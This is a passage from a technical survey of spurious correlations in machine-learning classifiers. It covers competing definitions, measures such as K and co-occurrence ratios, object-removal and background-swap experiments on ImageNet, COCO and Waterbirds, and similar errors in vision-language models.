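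Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a feature can correlate with the label without affecting it. His toy example uses restaurant reviews of either pizza or sushi, such as "The pizza was not too greasy". A review is about pizza and positive with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and about pizza and negative with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any review would not change its sentiment.

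A word can also affect the sentiment of a review without being correlated with it. Suppose that "was delicious", "was not delicious", "was disappointing" and "was not disappointing" are equally common. "Delicious" and "not" then each appear in as many negative reviews as positive ones. Neither word predicts the sentiment by itself, although adding or removing either one can reverse it. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation with a single feature is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. Identifying which correlations could harm a model requires knowledge of the subject.

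A child in a rocking chair is like the pizza example, because the chair would still be a rocking chair if a cat replaced the child. Similarly, erasing the cannon's smoke from the picture wouldn't change what the object is.

*UNMASK* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, combines the two views. It counts any attribute $a$ and label $y$ as spuriously correlated if

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y),$$

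but treats these pairs only as candidates. A second step tests which of them the trained classifier relies on.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of feature. Some, such as the punctuation in a review, are neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, and a good model should ignore them. Others, such as negation, are necessary but not sufficient, so even a perfect model has to use them. The child in the rocking chair is like punctuation. The snow leopard's markings are closer to negation, because they are important evidence that a network should combine with the animal's shape. Removing the network's response to black-and-white patterns would probably make it worse at recognising snow leopards.

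### Features that do not predict the label

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that first appeared in 2024, offers another definition. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* summarises it, a correlation is spurious if it connects the label with a feature that is not predictive. This fits the balanced test set of Waterbirds, where the background does not predict the label and a model that relies on it fails.

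A feature with no predictive value in the training data has no correlation for a model to learn. *DDB* (2025), which uses generated images to balance training data, has this problem in a single passage, where it describes spurious features as "not inherently predictive" and then expresses this as $P(y \mid s) \neq P(y)$, where $s$ is the spurious feature. Under this formula, the feature does carry information about the label, so the definition depends entirely on the word "inherently".

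*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. If every waterbird picture in a dataset has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label without error even though it has nothing to do with birds.

### The intended task

The survey calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to an input feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, however strong the correlation is. This definition includes the signature that correlates perfectly with the label, as well as world-induced correlations.

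A feature can therefore be spurious for one task and not for another. In Waterbirds, the background is spurious only because the task is to name the kind of bird. If the task were to name the habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be spurious, even though the images would be the same. Since bird and background agree in 95% of the training pictures, relabelling them by habitat would change only about 240 of the 4,795 labels. A network that had relied on the background to classify birds would then be a good habitat classifier.

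The weakness of this definition is that someone has to know which features are relevant, and a dataset of pictures and labels doesn't contain that information. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet picture labelled "tench", a freshwater fish, which shows a person posing proudly with a catch. Only the fish is relevant to a classifier that must choose one of the 1,000 classes, because they include "tench" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person". The photographer, however, might have said that the picture was of the person.

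ImageNet's task is equally vague about smoke. Smoke is irrelevant if the task is to recognise a cannon by its construction, but it is useful evidence if the task is to guess what a photograph is about, as is a child in a rocking chair. The sorting of the DenseNet-161 pairs makes most sense if the task is to recognise an object by its own appearance and by what it typically gives off, which is a compromise between the two.

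### Changes in the data, harm and human judgement

Many researchers call a correlation spurious if it fails on new data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal version. It divides a picture into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$ such that

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

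The core features of a class stay the same between training and testing, while the spurious ones change. For example, a new hospital may place the metal token elsewhere.

An advantage of this definition is that researchers can check it with a second dataset, but the answer depends on which dataset they choose. A black-headed gull loses its dark hood in winter. If the training pictures come from summer and the test pictures from winter, the hood counts as spurious, although it is part of the bird. Conversely, the link between children and diapers may hold in every realistic test, in which case it would not count as spurious. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in all possible data. Researchers therefore need to specify which changes a model should withstand, but they rarely do so.

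Another standard is whether relying on a correlation causes harm. Groups that are often targeted by online abuse appear more often in abusive messages, and this correlation is stable. But a filter that relies on it will also penalise harmless messages that mention those groups, for instance by treating the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. The correlation is therefore acceptable by the standard of stability but not by the standard of harm. The harm standard doesn't cover every case, however, because relying on the correlation between children and rocking chairs harms nobody and still looks like a mistake.

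Neuhaus and colleagues use a narrower, measurable definition of "harmful", under which a spurious feature of an ImageNet class is harmful if its presence alone is enough to make a network predict the class. Smoke would qualify if a network labeled it "cannon" with no cannon in the picture, but a child who only strengthens the evidence for a rocking chair already in the picture might not.

Other researchers compare the model with people and object to cues that a person would not use. For example, networks often rely on texture, while people rely more on shape. This standard would count against the link between "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle", since few people would see any connection. But Bell and Wang note that visual perception differs between cultures, so there may be no single human standard. In medicine, developers often want a model to do better than doctors, but this standard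 would wrongly rule out genuine signs of disease that the model finds and doctors overlook.

### How researchers decide in practice

Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers to see which of these standards researchers apply. They call the standards pragmatic frames, because researchers use each one to judge a correlation by how it affects some purpose. A paper could use more than one frame.

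| Standard | What the model should use | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Correlations that hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Correlations relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Correlations that a person would use | 53 | 18% |
| Causality | Causal relationships | 12 | 4% |

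The small number in the last row is the main finding. Researchers borrowed the word "spurious" from statistics, where it has a precise causal meaning, but they mostly call a correlation spurious when it doesn't suit their purpose. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on both the data and what the researcher expects.

The exact percentages are less certain, since they depend on how the two authors interpreted passages that were sometimes vague. They also developed the four pragmatic frames from 65 of the papers and then applied them to the other 222, which may have made a fifth frame harder to notice. Still, the gap between 4% and the other figures is too large for these problems to explain.

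Often the choice of standard makes no difference. The metal token is irrelevant to the lungs, it may fail in another hospital, no doctor would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. The choice matters more for natural resemblance. The researchers who sorted the DenseNet-161 pairs judged them by relevance, which they could do by looking at the pictures. To judge the same pairs by generalisability, they would have needed new pictures, such as ones of cannons that aren't firing.

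Researchers also use different terms for the same problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list five: distributionally robust optimisation, invariant risk minimisation, shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. Delzer and Bender found that researchers too often cite only work from their own community.

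These terms differ in meaning. Distributionally robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation are training methods. The first includes training for the worst group, and the second is meant to find features that are stable across several sets of data. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn easy features, and "shortcut learning" and "Clever Hans" describe the resulting behaviour.

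The division between research communities can keep effective methods out of standard comparisons. Delzer and Bender compared repair methods from different communities on small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered versions of the training images to show the network where its reasoning fails, performed most consistently. The method comes from research on explaining models, and as far as they knew, the standard comparisons of robust training methods had never included it.

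### How much a spurious factor matters

Even when researchers agree that an attribute is spurious, it may have little effect on a model. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) argues that the effect depends on how strongly the attribute correlates with the label, how easily the model can learn it, and how easily the model can learn the intended task. Mutual information, a common measure, covers only the correlation. Replacing every background in Waterbirds with noise would not change the mutual information between the original background labels and the kinds of bird, but no network could then use the backgrounds.

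Their alternative, $K$, compares two versions of the same network. One has ordinary training ($M_{\text{ERM}}$). In the other ($M_{\text{RW}}$), each picture has a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, meaning its combination of label and attribute. The 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, for instance, each get a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86. This discourages the network from relying on the background. The measure is

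$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})},$$

where $X_{\text{wg}}$ and $Y_{\text{wg}}$ are the test pictures and correct labels of the worst group. If $K$ is high, the reweighted network assigns these labels a much higher probability, so the spurious correlation was a large part of the difficulty. If it is near zero, discouraging the shortcut made little difference.

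Bell and colleagues tested the measure by altering datasets. $K$ rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered $K$, because the backgrounds became less useful, while adding noise to the birds raised it. Background noise did not lower $K$ when the dataset had no correlation. $K$ also detected the correlation less well as they randomly gave more pictures the wrong background label.

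They then computed $K$ for benchmarks, the standard datasets researchers use to compare repair methods. They created two of the datasets below. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, and Animals vs. Plants has a geographic correlation that is hard to see in the pictures.

| Benchmark | Task | Correlated attribute | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Perceived gender | 2.39 |
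| CheXpert | Chest X-ray with or without a finding | Patient's race and gender | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land | 1.32 |
| Citybirds | Waterbird or landbird | Urban or rural scene | 1.32 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Animal or plant | Asia or Europe | 0.22 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 0.18 |
| ImageNetBG | Nine broad ImageNet classes | Background (not labelled) | −0.01 |
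| NICO++ | Common objects, plants and animals | Setting, such as grass or dim light | −0.47 |

The differences help explain why benchmarks disagree about which repair works best. In earlier published results, retraining only the last layer on balanced data was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. The low $K$ of NICO++ suggests that its pictures are hard mainly for reasons other than spurious correlation. ImageNetBG failed as a test because an ordinary network was about equally accurate on all its groups and the repair methods all scored about the same.

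Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute $K$ for their own data and choose the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. In their trial on eight datasets, the method chosen this way had the highest worst-group accuracy, or tied for it, on five. Most of the gains were small. On CelebA, for example, it reached 87.41%, compared with 87.22% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks. On MetaShift, it reached only 72.31%, compared with 80.00% for the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks. Matching on $K$ is therefore a reasonable starting point, but not a substitute for testing several methods.

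$K$ also requires a label for the attribute in every picture. To find out how much smoke matters for "cannon", someone would first have to mark which ImageNet pictures contain smoke. $K$ would then measure how much the absence of smoke affects the network's performance on cannons. Whether the network should be allowed to use smoke would still depend on the task.

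## Objects that frequently appear together

The largest of the three categories is co-occurring objects, such as the child in the rocking chair. Some objects are common in all kinds of photographs, so deciding whether an object appears unusually often in pictures of a class requires a baseline.

### Measuring co-occurrence

The usual measure compares how often object $B$ appears in pictures of class $A$ with how often it appears overall:

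$$R(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)} .$$

Suppose that 10,000 photographs include 200 with a keyboard, 500 with a monitor and 150 with both. Monitors appear in 75% of the keyboard photographs but only 5% of all photographs, so the ratio is 15. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. The ratio also measures how useful one object is for predicting the other. Knowing that a photograph contains a monitor raises the probability of a keyboard from 2% to 30%, also a factor of 15.

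*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) uses the logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information (PMI). *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) uses the share $P(B \mid A)$, which can differ from $P(A \mid B)$. It studies COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. At least 90% of COCO's pictures of skateboards, surfboards, tennis rackets and handbags also show a person, but most of its pictures of people show no skateboard.

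The share and the ratio can rank pairs differently. If people appeared in half of all photographs and in 90% of those containing a given object, the ratio would be only 1.8, far below the 15 for keyboards and monitors. For something as common as a person, the ratio alone can hide a strong dependence.

### One label for several objects

Take a picture of a coffeepot and a cup with the single label "coffeepot". For each training picture $x$, standard training changes the weight between feature $j$ and class $k$ by an amount proportional to

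$$(y_k - p_k)\,\phi_j(x),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. If feature $j$ responds to cups, its weight for "coffeepot" goes up. Its weight for "cup" goes down, even though the picture shows a cup. Pictures labelled "cup" have the opposite effect, and the weights settle at a compromise in which a cup is partial evidence for a coffeepot.

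Labelling every object would remove the false penalty for "cup", but cups would still predict coffeepots. Classifiers trained on COCO rely on co-occurring objects even though the dataset has a separate yes-or-no label for each of 80 kinds of object.

### Class pairs and wrong labels

DenseNet-161 links "cup", "espresso maker", "coffeepot" and "teapot" because these objects often appear in the background of each other's pictures. It links "plate" to "Dungeness crab", whose top pictures show cooked crab on a plate. It also links "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, to "bee", and "hay" to "harvester". All of these objects have their own classes, unlike the child in the rocking chair, so a high "plate" logit for a crab on a plate is correct.

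The category also includes mislabelled pictures, such as the tigers in "tiger cat", a class meant for striped domestic cats. This grouping is defensible because mislabelled pictures, like pictures with co-occurring objects, have one class's label but show an object from another class. A count based on labels can't separate the two cases either, since tigers are much more common in pictures labelled "tiger cat" than in ImageNet as a whole.

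Counting which objects appear together separates co-occurrence from mislabelling. Plates and cooked crabs appear in the same picture, but cats and tigers almost never do. Correcting the label fixes the tiger problem but can't fix the crab problem, because the crab picture already has the right label. A network that predicts "tiger cat" for a tiger is also using the animal itself, as its labels require, rather than something next to it. Mislabelling therefore belongs in its own category, and 32% is an upper limit for co-occurrence in the count.

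Neuhaus and colleagues noticed that the object is often missing from test pictures of "balance beam" and "puck" after standard cropping. A photograph of hockey players and a puck may be labelled correctly, but if the crop leaves out the puck, the network in effect receives a mislabelled picture. ImageNet also has overlapping classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which even careful labelling could not separate.

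### Removing an object

Shetty and colleagues tested whether a classifier relied on co-occurring objects by erasing objects from images. They cut out one object at a time using COCO's outlines, and a separate network filled the hole with plausible background. The classifier, based on the 2014 network VGG-19, then scored each of the 80 kinds of object separately in the edited images.

Let $S_k(I - c)$ be the score for class $k$ after they removed object $c$ from picture $I$. The classifier fails the test if

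$$\min_{c \neq k} S_k(I - c) < S_k(I - k),$$

that is, if removing some other object lowers the score for "keyboard" more than removing the keyboard does.

The classifier failed in 34% of cases. The rate was 58% for keyboards and 95% for computer mice. Average precision, which measures how well the scores rank pictures with an object above pictures without it, was still 0.88 out of 1 for mice. Elephants, zebras and giraffes, which look distinctive, did well on both measures. Shetty and colleagues suggest that classifiers overuse context when a small object usually appears with one that is easier to detect. This agrees with the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, in which networks favoured features that were easy to extract.

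In one picture, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard erased and the monitors left in, but 1.99 with the monitors erased and the keyboard left in. These appear to be raw scores, which would convert to probabilities of about 99% and 88%. The classifier could still detect the keyboard without the monitors, but it was more confident that a keyboard was present when only the keyboard had been erased. Shetty and colleagues also report that it often missed keyboards without a monitor nearby. The failure rate doesn't directly measure these misses, because it only compares scores. It is also a strict test, since a picture with many objects has many chances to fail. When they used the average score instead of the minimum, the failure rate was 24%.

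Erasing an object can leave traces that affect the result. To check for this, Shetty and colleagues erased a region of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. In their examples, the output barely changed. They ran this check on a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, not on the classifier. The segmentation network also depended on context. Removing a car noticeably changed the network's results for the road in 21% of pictures and for the sidewalk in 22%. In unedited photographs, the overlap between the predicted and true sidewalk was also lower without cars, at 0.40 compared with 0.67 in pictures with them.

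Training on edited pictures reduced the dependence. With an added penalty for failing the test, the classifier's failure rate fell from 34% to 25% overall, from 95% to 36% for mice, and from 58% to 28% for keyboards. Its mean average precision stayed at 0.60 on ordinary COCO pictures and rose from 0.50 to 0.52 on real photographs of objects in unusual situations. Simply removing random objects during training raised precision on those photographs to 0.54, even though the failure rate was still 32%, so the test on edited pictures is an imperfect guide to performance on real ones.

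### Showing only the co-occurring object

In 2023, Neuhaus and colleagues searched ImageNet for features that are harmful in their sense, meaning that they can produce the class by themselves. To find candidates, they split each logit into components,

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}(x) + \text{constant},$$

each of which captures one way in which the training pictures of class $k$ vary. One component of "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15% of the class's training pictures, and part of one in another 15%.

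A person looked at ten components for every class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 spurious features in 230 classes. Some of these features, such as the graffiti on freight cars, are not separate objects in the usual sense.

They then searched a collection of 9 million photographs for pictures that showed the feature without the class. Four networks all labeled some pictures of feeders "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present, including pictures with a bee on the feeder. "Bee" is also an ImageNet class, so the feeder influenced the label more than an object that had its own label.

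Neuhaus and colleagues built their benchmark of 100 spurious features from such pictures, with 75 photographs for each feature. They included only photographs that at least two of the four networks had misclassified. The benchmark is useful for comparing networks, but it can't show how often a network would misclassify an ordinary picture of a feeder.

The same components provide a repair. If $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$, the corrected logit is

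$$f_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_{kl}(x), 0),$$

which removes their positive contributions without retraining. In the network used for the search, the benchmark score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of that loss came from pictures such as the cropped hockey scenes, where the original network could only have been right by using the context. In VOLO-D5, a much more accurate network, the score rose from 0.882 to 0.907 with no loss of accuracy.

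### Finding co-occurring objects in the weights

A more recent method looks for these associations in a classifier's weights. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, call it BEE, though an earlier version was called WASP. They add a final layer to CLIP and set each class's initial weights to CLIP's representation of the class name. After training the layer on ImageNet, they compare the weights with phrases from automatic captions of the training pictures. A filter first removes phrases that name a class or something closely related. The remaining phrases get the score

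$$s_{k,c} = w_k^{\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top} M(c),$$

where $M(c)$ is CLIP's representation of phrase $c$. A phrase scores highly if it is much closer to class $k$ than to the class it fits least. The method doesn't need any pictures in which the correlation fails, so it can find shortcuts that the validation set would not reveal.

To test three of the associations, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 with the suspected cue added. The classifier never chose the wrong class listed in the table when the animal appeared alone.

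| Animal | Added to the picture | Correct without addition | Correct with addition | Wrong class with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck (93.4%) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man in a chair reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword (36.6%) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster (37.2%) |

The firemen are the clearest case of a co-occurring object. Newspapers often contain crosswords, so the second example is close to a part-whole relationship. Shrimp look somewhat like lobsters, so the third may partly reflect a natural resemblance. The newspaper pictures also add a man and a chair, which could make the dog harder to recognise, so the rise in "crossword" from zero is better evidence than the fall in accuracy.

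The size of the effect depends on the pictures. On 20 pictures of a peafowl and a firefighter made with a different image generator, the classifier was right half the time and answered "fire truck" the other half. The effect also depends on the network. On the original pictures of firemen and peafowl, AlexNet, a design from 2012, got 4.6% right, and DenseNet-161 got 52.8%. ResNet-50 got 30.1% with its original weights and 80.1% with a newer set. The best large vision transformer got 99.7%. Păduraru and colleagues emphasise that the problem affects many kinds of network, but some networks make almost no errors on this example.

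### Vision-language models

Co-occurrence also affects models that learn from image captions instead of a fixed list of classes. Qu and Xie calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in the 400 million captions used to train a version of CLIP. PMI measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. They generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object and something else. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest.

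An image generator may draw unusual combinations badly, so they also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points. Training on pasted pictures reduced it to 1 point on new pictures of the same kind but made little difference on the generated ones. A larger model didn't help much either. Its gap was 13.4 points, compared with 14.8 for the smallest. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) offers the explanation that CLIP's training, which pulls matching images and captions together, most strongly reinforces the link between an object and its surroundings when their PMI is high.

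These associations are hard to guess from how similar the objects are. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had multimodal systems repeatedly turn a picture into text and back, and recorded how often two objects stayed together. Across 246 pairs, this frequency had almost no correlation with similarity in meaning (0.05) and a weak negative correlation with visual similarity (−0.18).

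Models that answer questions about pictures can report an absent object because it often appears with something in the picture. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports high accuracy on questions about randomly chosen absent objects, but lower accuracy when the absent object usually accompanies something in the picture. A general tendency to answer "yes" would affect both kinds of question, so the random objects are a useful control. *HII-DPO* (2026) finds similar errors in descriptions of scenes from which a prominent object has been erased.

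In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied the removal test to recent open models. They erased one of two objects that usually go together in 1,595 photographs and asked the models about the missing one. For example, they removed the wheels from a skateboard and asked what material the wheels were made of. A version of Qwen3-VL had the highest accuracy, 64.5%, which fell to 58.9% when it had to reason step by step. Average accuracy was 57.8% for direct questions but 31.6% for questions with an absurd alternative, such as whether there were wheels or chicken wings under the skateboard. Some of the errors on the latter may come from the forced choice between two wrong answers. The study didn't include the leading commercial models.

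### Parts, tools and people

Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to classify the wrong answers. It attributed 26.9% to a missing part of a visible object, 33.2% to a missing participant in an activity, and 34.8% to an object typical of the scene. The skateboard's wheels belong to the first group, but they don't count as a co-occurring object here because they are part of the skateboard.

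When two objects frequently appear together, whether one is a spurious feature for recognizing the other depends on which one the label names. Wheels have a very high co-occurrence ratio with cars, and a network should use them to recognize a car because they are a core feature of it. But ImageNet also has a class called "car wheel". The rest of the car is not part of the wheel, so for that class it is a co-occurring object, and a network that relies on it may miss a wheel leaning against a garage wall.

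Automatic methods can mistake part of an object for a spurious feature. On ImageNet, BEE uses WordNet to filter its list of possible spurious features for a class, removing types of that class and broader categories that contain it. A headlight is part of a car, but it is neither a type of car nor a broader category, so it could remain on the list for "sports car".

Tools are easier to classify when they are shown in use, such as a harvester with hay or a tennis racket with a player. The hay and the player show what the tool is for, but they are co-occurring objects because the tool's class doesn't depend on them. They can help when the tool is small or blurred. In one of Shetty and colleagues' pictures, the "frisbee" score was higher for a person without a frisbee than for a frisbee without the person.

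Whether a person is part of what the label names or a co-occurring object depends on the class. The person is part of the label in "scuba diver" but a co-occurring object in "rocking chair". A classifier can also use other objects to recognize people. In one COCO picture with a small, distant person, erasing the person and leaving a kite gave a higher "person" score than erasing the kite. The case of fishermen and fish is less clear, because they usually appear with water as well.

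### When context is good evidence

One objection to treating co-occurring objects as spurious is that context often helps. People recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, especially when the picture is poor. Shetty and colleagues found that removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot in 50% of cases, often to "trash can". They call this dependence reasonable and harmless, because an empty pot looks like a trash can. Neuhaus and colleagues also accept that people use context to become more confident.

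A classifier should rely on context only as much as the data justify, and less when the object's usual place is clearly visible. In the worked example, a monitor raises the probability of a keyboard to 30%, which is sensible if the desk is outside the picture. If the desk is visible and empty, the probability should be close to zero, however many monitors there are. A score equivalent to 99% for an erased keyboard is therefore not a reasonable use of context.

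Păduraru and colleagues note that reducing reliance on spurious features often lowers average accuracy, because those features predict the label in ordinary data. But this drop is not inevitable. Shetty and colleagues' classifier kept its average precision on ordinary photographs after training on images with objects erased, so at least some of its earlier reliance on context had not helped.

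## Shared backgrounds

Erasing a monitor from a photograph can't show whether a classifier relies on the background, because researchers fill the hole with more background. To test that, they have to decide which parts of the picture are background and then replace them.

### Three definitions

The simplest definition is everything outside the object. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, use a mask $m$ that is 1 at every pixel of the object and 0 elsewhere. It splits a picture $x$ into a foreground and a background,

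$$x_{\mathrm{fg}} = x \odot m, \qquad x_{\mathrm{bg}} = x \odot (1 - m),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Once the mask exists, a program can apply this definition without knowing what else the picture shows. But the plate under a cooked crab, the child in a rocking chair and the watermark in a corner all become background, so the three categories are no longer exclusive. The count of DenseNet-161 pairs attributed 123 of 469 unintended links to a background. By the mask definition, nearly all 469 would qualify, except for mislabelled pictures and watermarks printed across the object.

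The result also depends on how researchers make the mask. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) studies how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, using masks from a program that outlines whatever a text prompt names. According to the paper's supplement, the prompt contains the class name and the words "foreground objects", so that a distracting bucket counts as foreground. Roder and Schweighofer would count the same bucket as background.

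"Background" can also mean the type of scene, such as a beach or a kitchen. The scene type describes the whole picture, which can include separate objects. For example, one background in *Concept Regions Matter* is a crowded marketplace, and its people and stalls are part of what makes it a marketplace.

The narrowest definition covers only uncountable surfaces and materials, such as snow, grass or water. It separates backgrounds from co-occurring objects such as a stall, which is countable, and from unnatural factors such as a watermark, which is not part of the scene. However, it leaves out kitchens, stadiums and even mountains. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) sorted 1,137 backgrounds by content, and their list mixes all three definitions, with snow and sand, forests and stadiums, but also tables, sofas and people.

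The three categories are exclusive only if the background is defined as what is left of the setting without the labelled object, any other separate objects and any added marks. The DenseNet-161 pairs seem to be sorted roughly this way.

### The five groups in DenseNet-161

The researchers who sorted the pairs named five backgrounds that link classes in this network.

| Background | Classes |
|---|---|
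| Snow | Snowmobile, ski, shovel |
| Mountain | Alp, marmot, mountain bike, mountain tent |
| Underwater | Snorkel, coral reef, scuba diver, stingray |
| Savannah | Zebra, impala, gazelle, prairie chicken, bustard |
| Water | Pier, speedboat, seashore, killer whale |

The top pictures in each group had only the background in common. The table is only a sample, since its classes can form at most 31 pairs within their groups.

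Whether two classes share only a background is easier to judge by eye for some pairs than for others. Zebras, impalas and gazelles are all hoofed grazing animals, so their logits might rise together even without any grass. A zebra and a bustard look nothing alike, so a link between them is better evidence that the shared savannah background is the cause. The underwater pictures share a bluish tint, and a network that responded only to the colour would produce the same links as one that recognised the setting.

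"Alp", "seashore" and "coral reef" are harder cases because the scene is the class itself. A mountain is the core feature of "alp" but a spurious factor for "marmot". If the "coral reef" logit rises on a picture of a stingray above a reef, that response is correct because the reef is there. The dependence is unintended only if the "stingray" logit rises on a reef with no stingray. Up to nine of the 31 pairs include one of these three classes, and in those pairs the scene is a background for only one of the two classes.

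The mountain is a spurious factor for "mountain tent", as it is for "mountain bike", even though the name mentions the scene. The name indicates where people use the tent, and the same tent pitched on a lawn would still deserve the label. CLIP could still make errors because it may match the word "mountain" directly to the scenery.

### Swapping the background

In a swap experiment, researchers cut the object out of its picture and paste it onto another background. The object stays the same, so any change in the prediction must come from the new background or from the cutting and pasting. To separate these two causes, researchers need a control in which they paste the object onto a different background that suits it.

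Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built this control into ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. In one version, each object appears on a background from another picture of its own class. In a second version, the background comes from a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges and traces of the old background, so the difference in accuracy,

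$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{same class}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random class}},$$

measures the effect of a matching background.

Five networks trained on the whole of ImageNet correctly classified 70–85% of the pictures with same-class backgrounds and 56–78% of those with random ones, with gaps of 6 to 14 percentage points. Networks trained only on the nine broad classes had larger gaps, from 13 to 22 points. When Xiao and colleagues trained on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, even though telling many kinds of dog apart requires looking at the dog. Training on more pictures barely changed the gap.

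Networks trained on pictures with the object removed classified 40–50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the hole left by the object rather than the scenery, because the size of the hole reveals the size of the object. Even a network trained only on objects against black classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly.

Random backgrounds don't measure the worst case. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background could do this for up to 52% of non-insect objects. They also report that ordinarily trained networks needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly, meaning that the network was right on the original but wrong when the background was replaced with a random one. This figure has no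 control in which objects are pasted onto backgrounds from their own class, so it includes errors caused by the pasting.

These results describe networks from 2020 and earlier. The more accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, yet their accuracy fell less when a random background replaced one from the object's class. Researchers still use the test images. For example, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each object on a same-class background with the same object, in the same position, on a random background.

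### Training on swapped backgrounds

Swapping backgrounds during training can also reduce a network's reliance on them. When Xiao and colleagues trained on images with random backgrounds, accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, though accuracy on the originals fell somewhat.

Roder and Schweighofer automate this with AutoBackSwap. A person roughly marks the object, patch by patch, in a few hundred images (287 for Waterbirds), and a small network learns from these to find the object in the rest. A second network fills the holes left by the objects in the backgrounds. While the classifier trains, the method pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

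The advantage is largest when the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation. Roder and Schweighofer removed every mismatched bird from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 33.4% with standard training. With training aimed at the worst group, it fell from 82.2% to 27.6% because there were no mismatched birds to learn from. The best earlier method reached 79.1%, and Roder and Schweighofer's method exceeded that by 13.1 points.

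Their method depends on the mask covering the whole bird. A slightly oversized mask did little harm, but performance dropped sharply when the mask left parts of the bird in the background. Swapping backgrounds moves everything outside the mask together, so it should also break correlations with nearby objects and with watermarks in the corner. An improvement after swapping therefore doesn't show which kind of factor the network had used.

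### How recognition falls with distance

A randomly chosen background may be almost right for an object or completely implausible. Bersch and colleagues measured how much this matters. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes and pasted in other objects, producing 953,862 pictures from 260 backgrounds and 918 object classes. For each background, they ranked the object classes by their distance from the class originally shown there. They used the cosine distance between the two classes' final-layer weights, standardised and averaged over ten networks.

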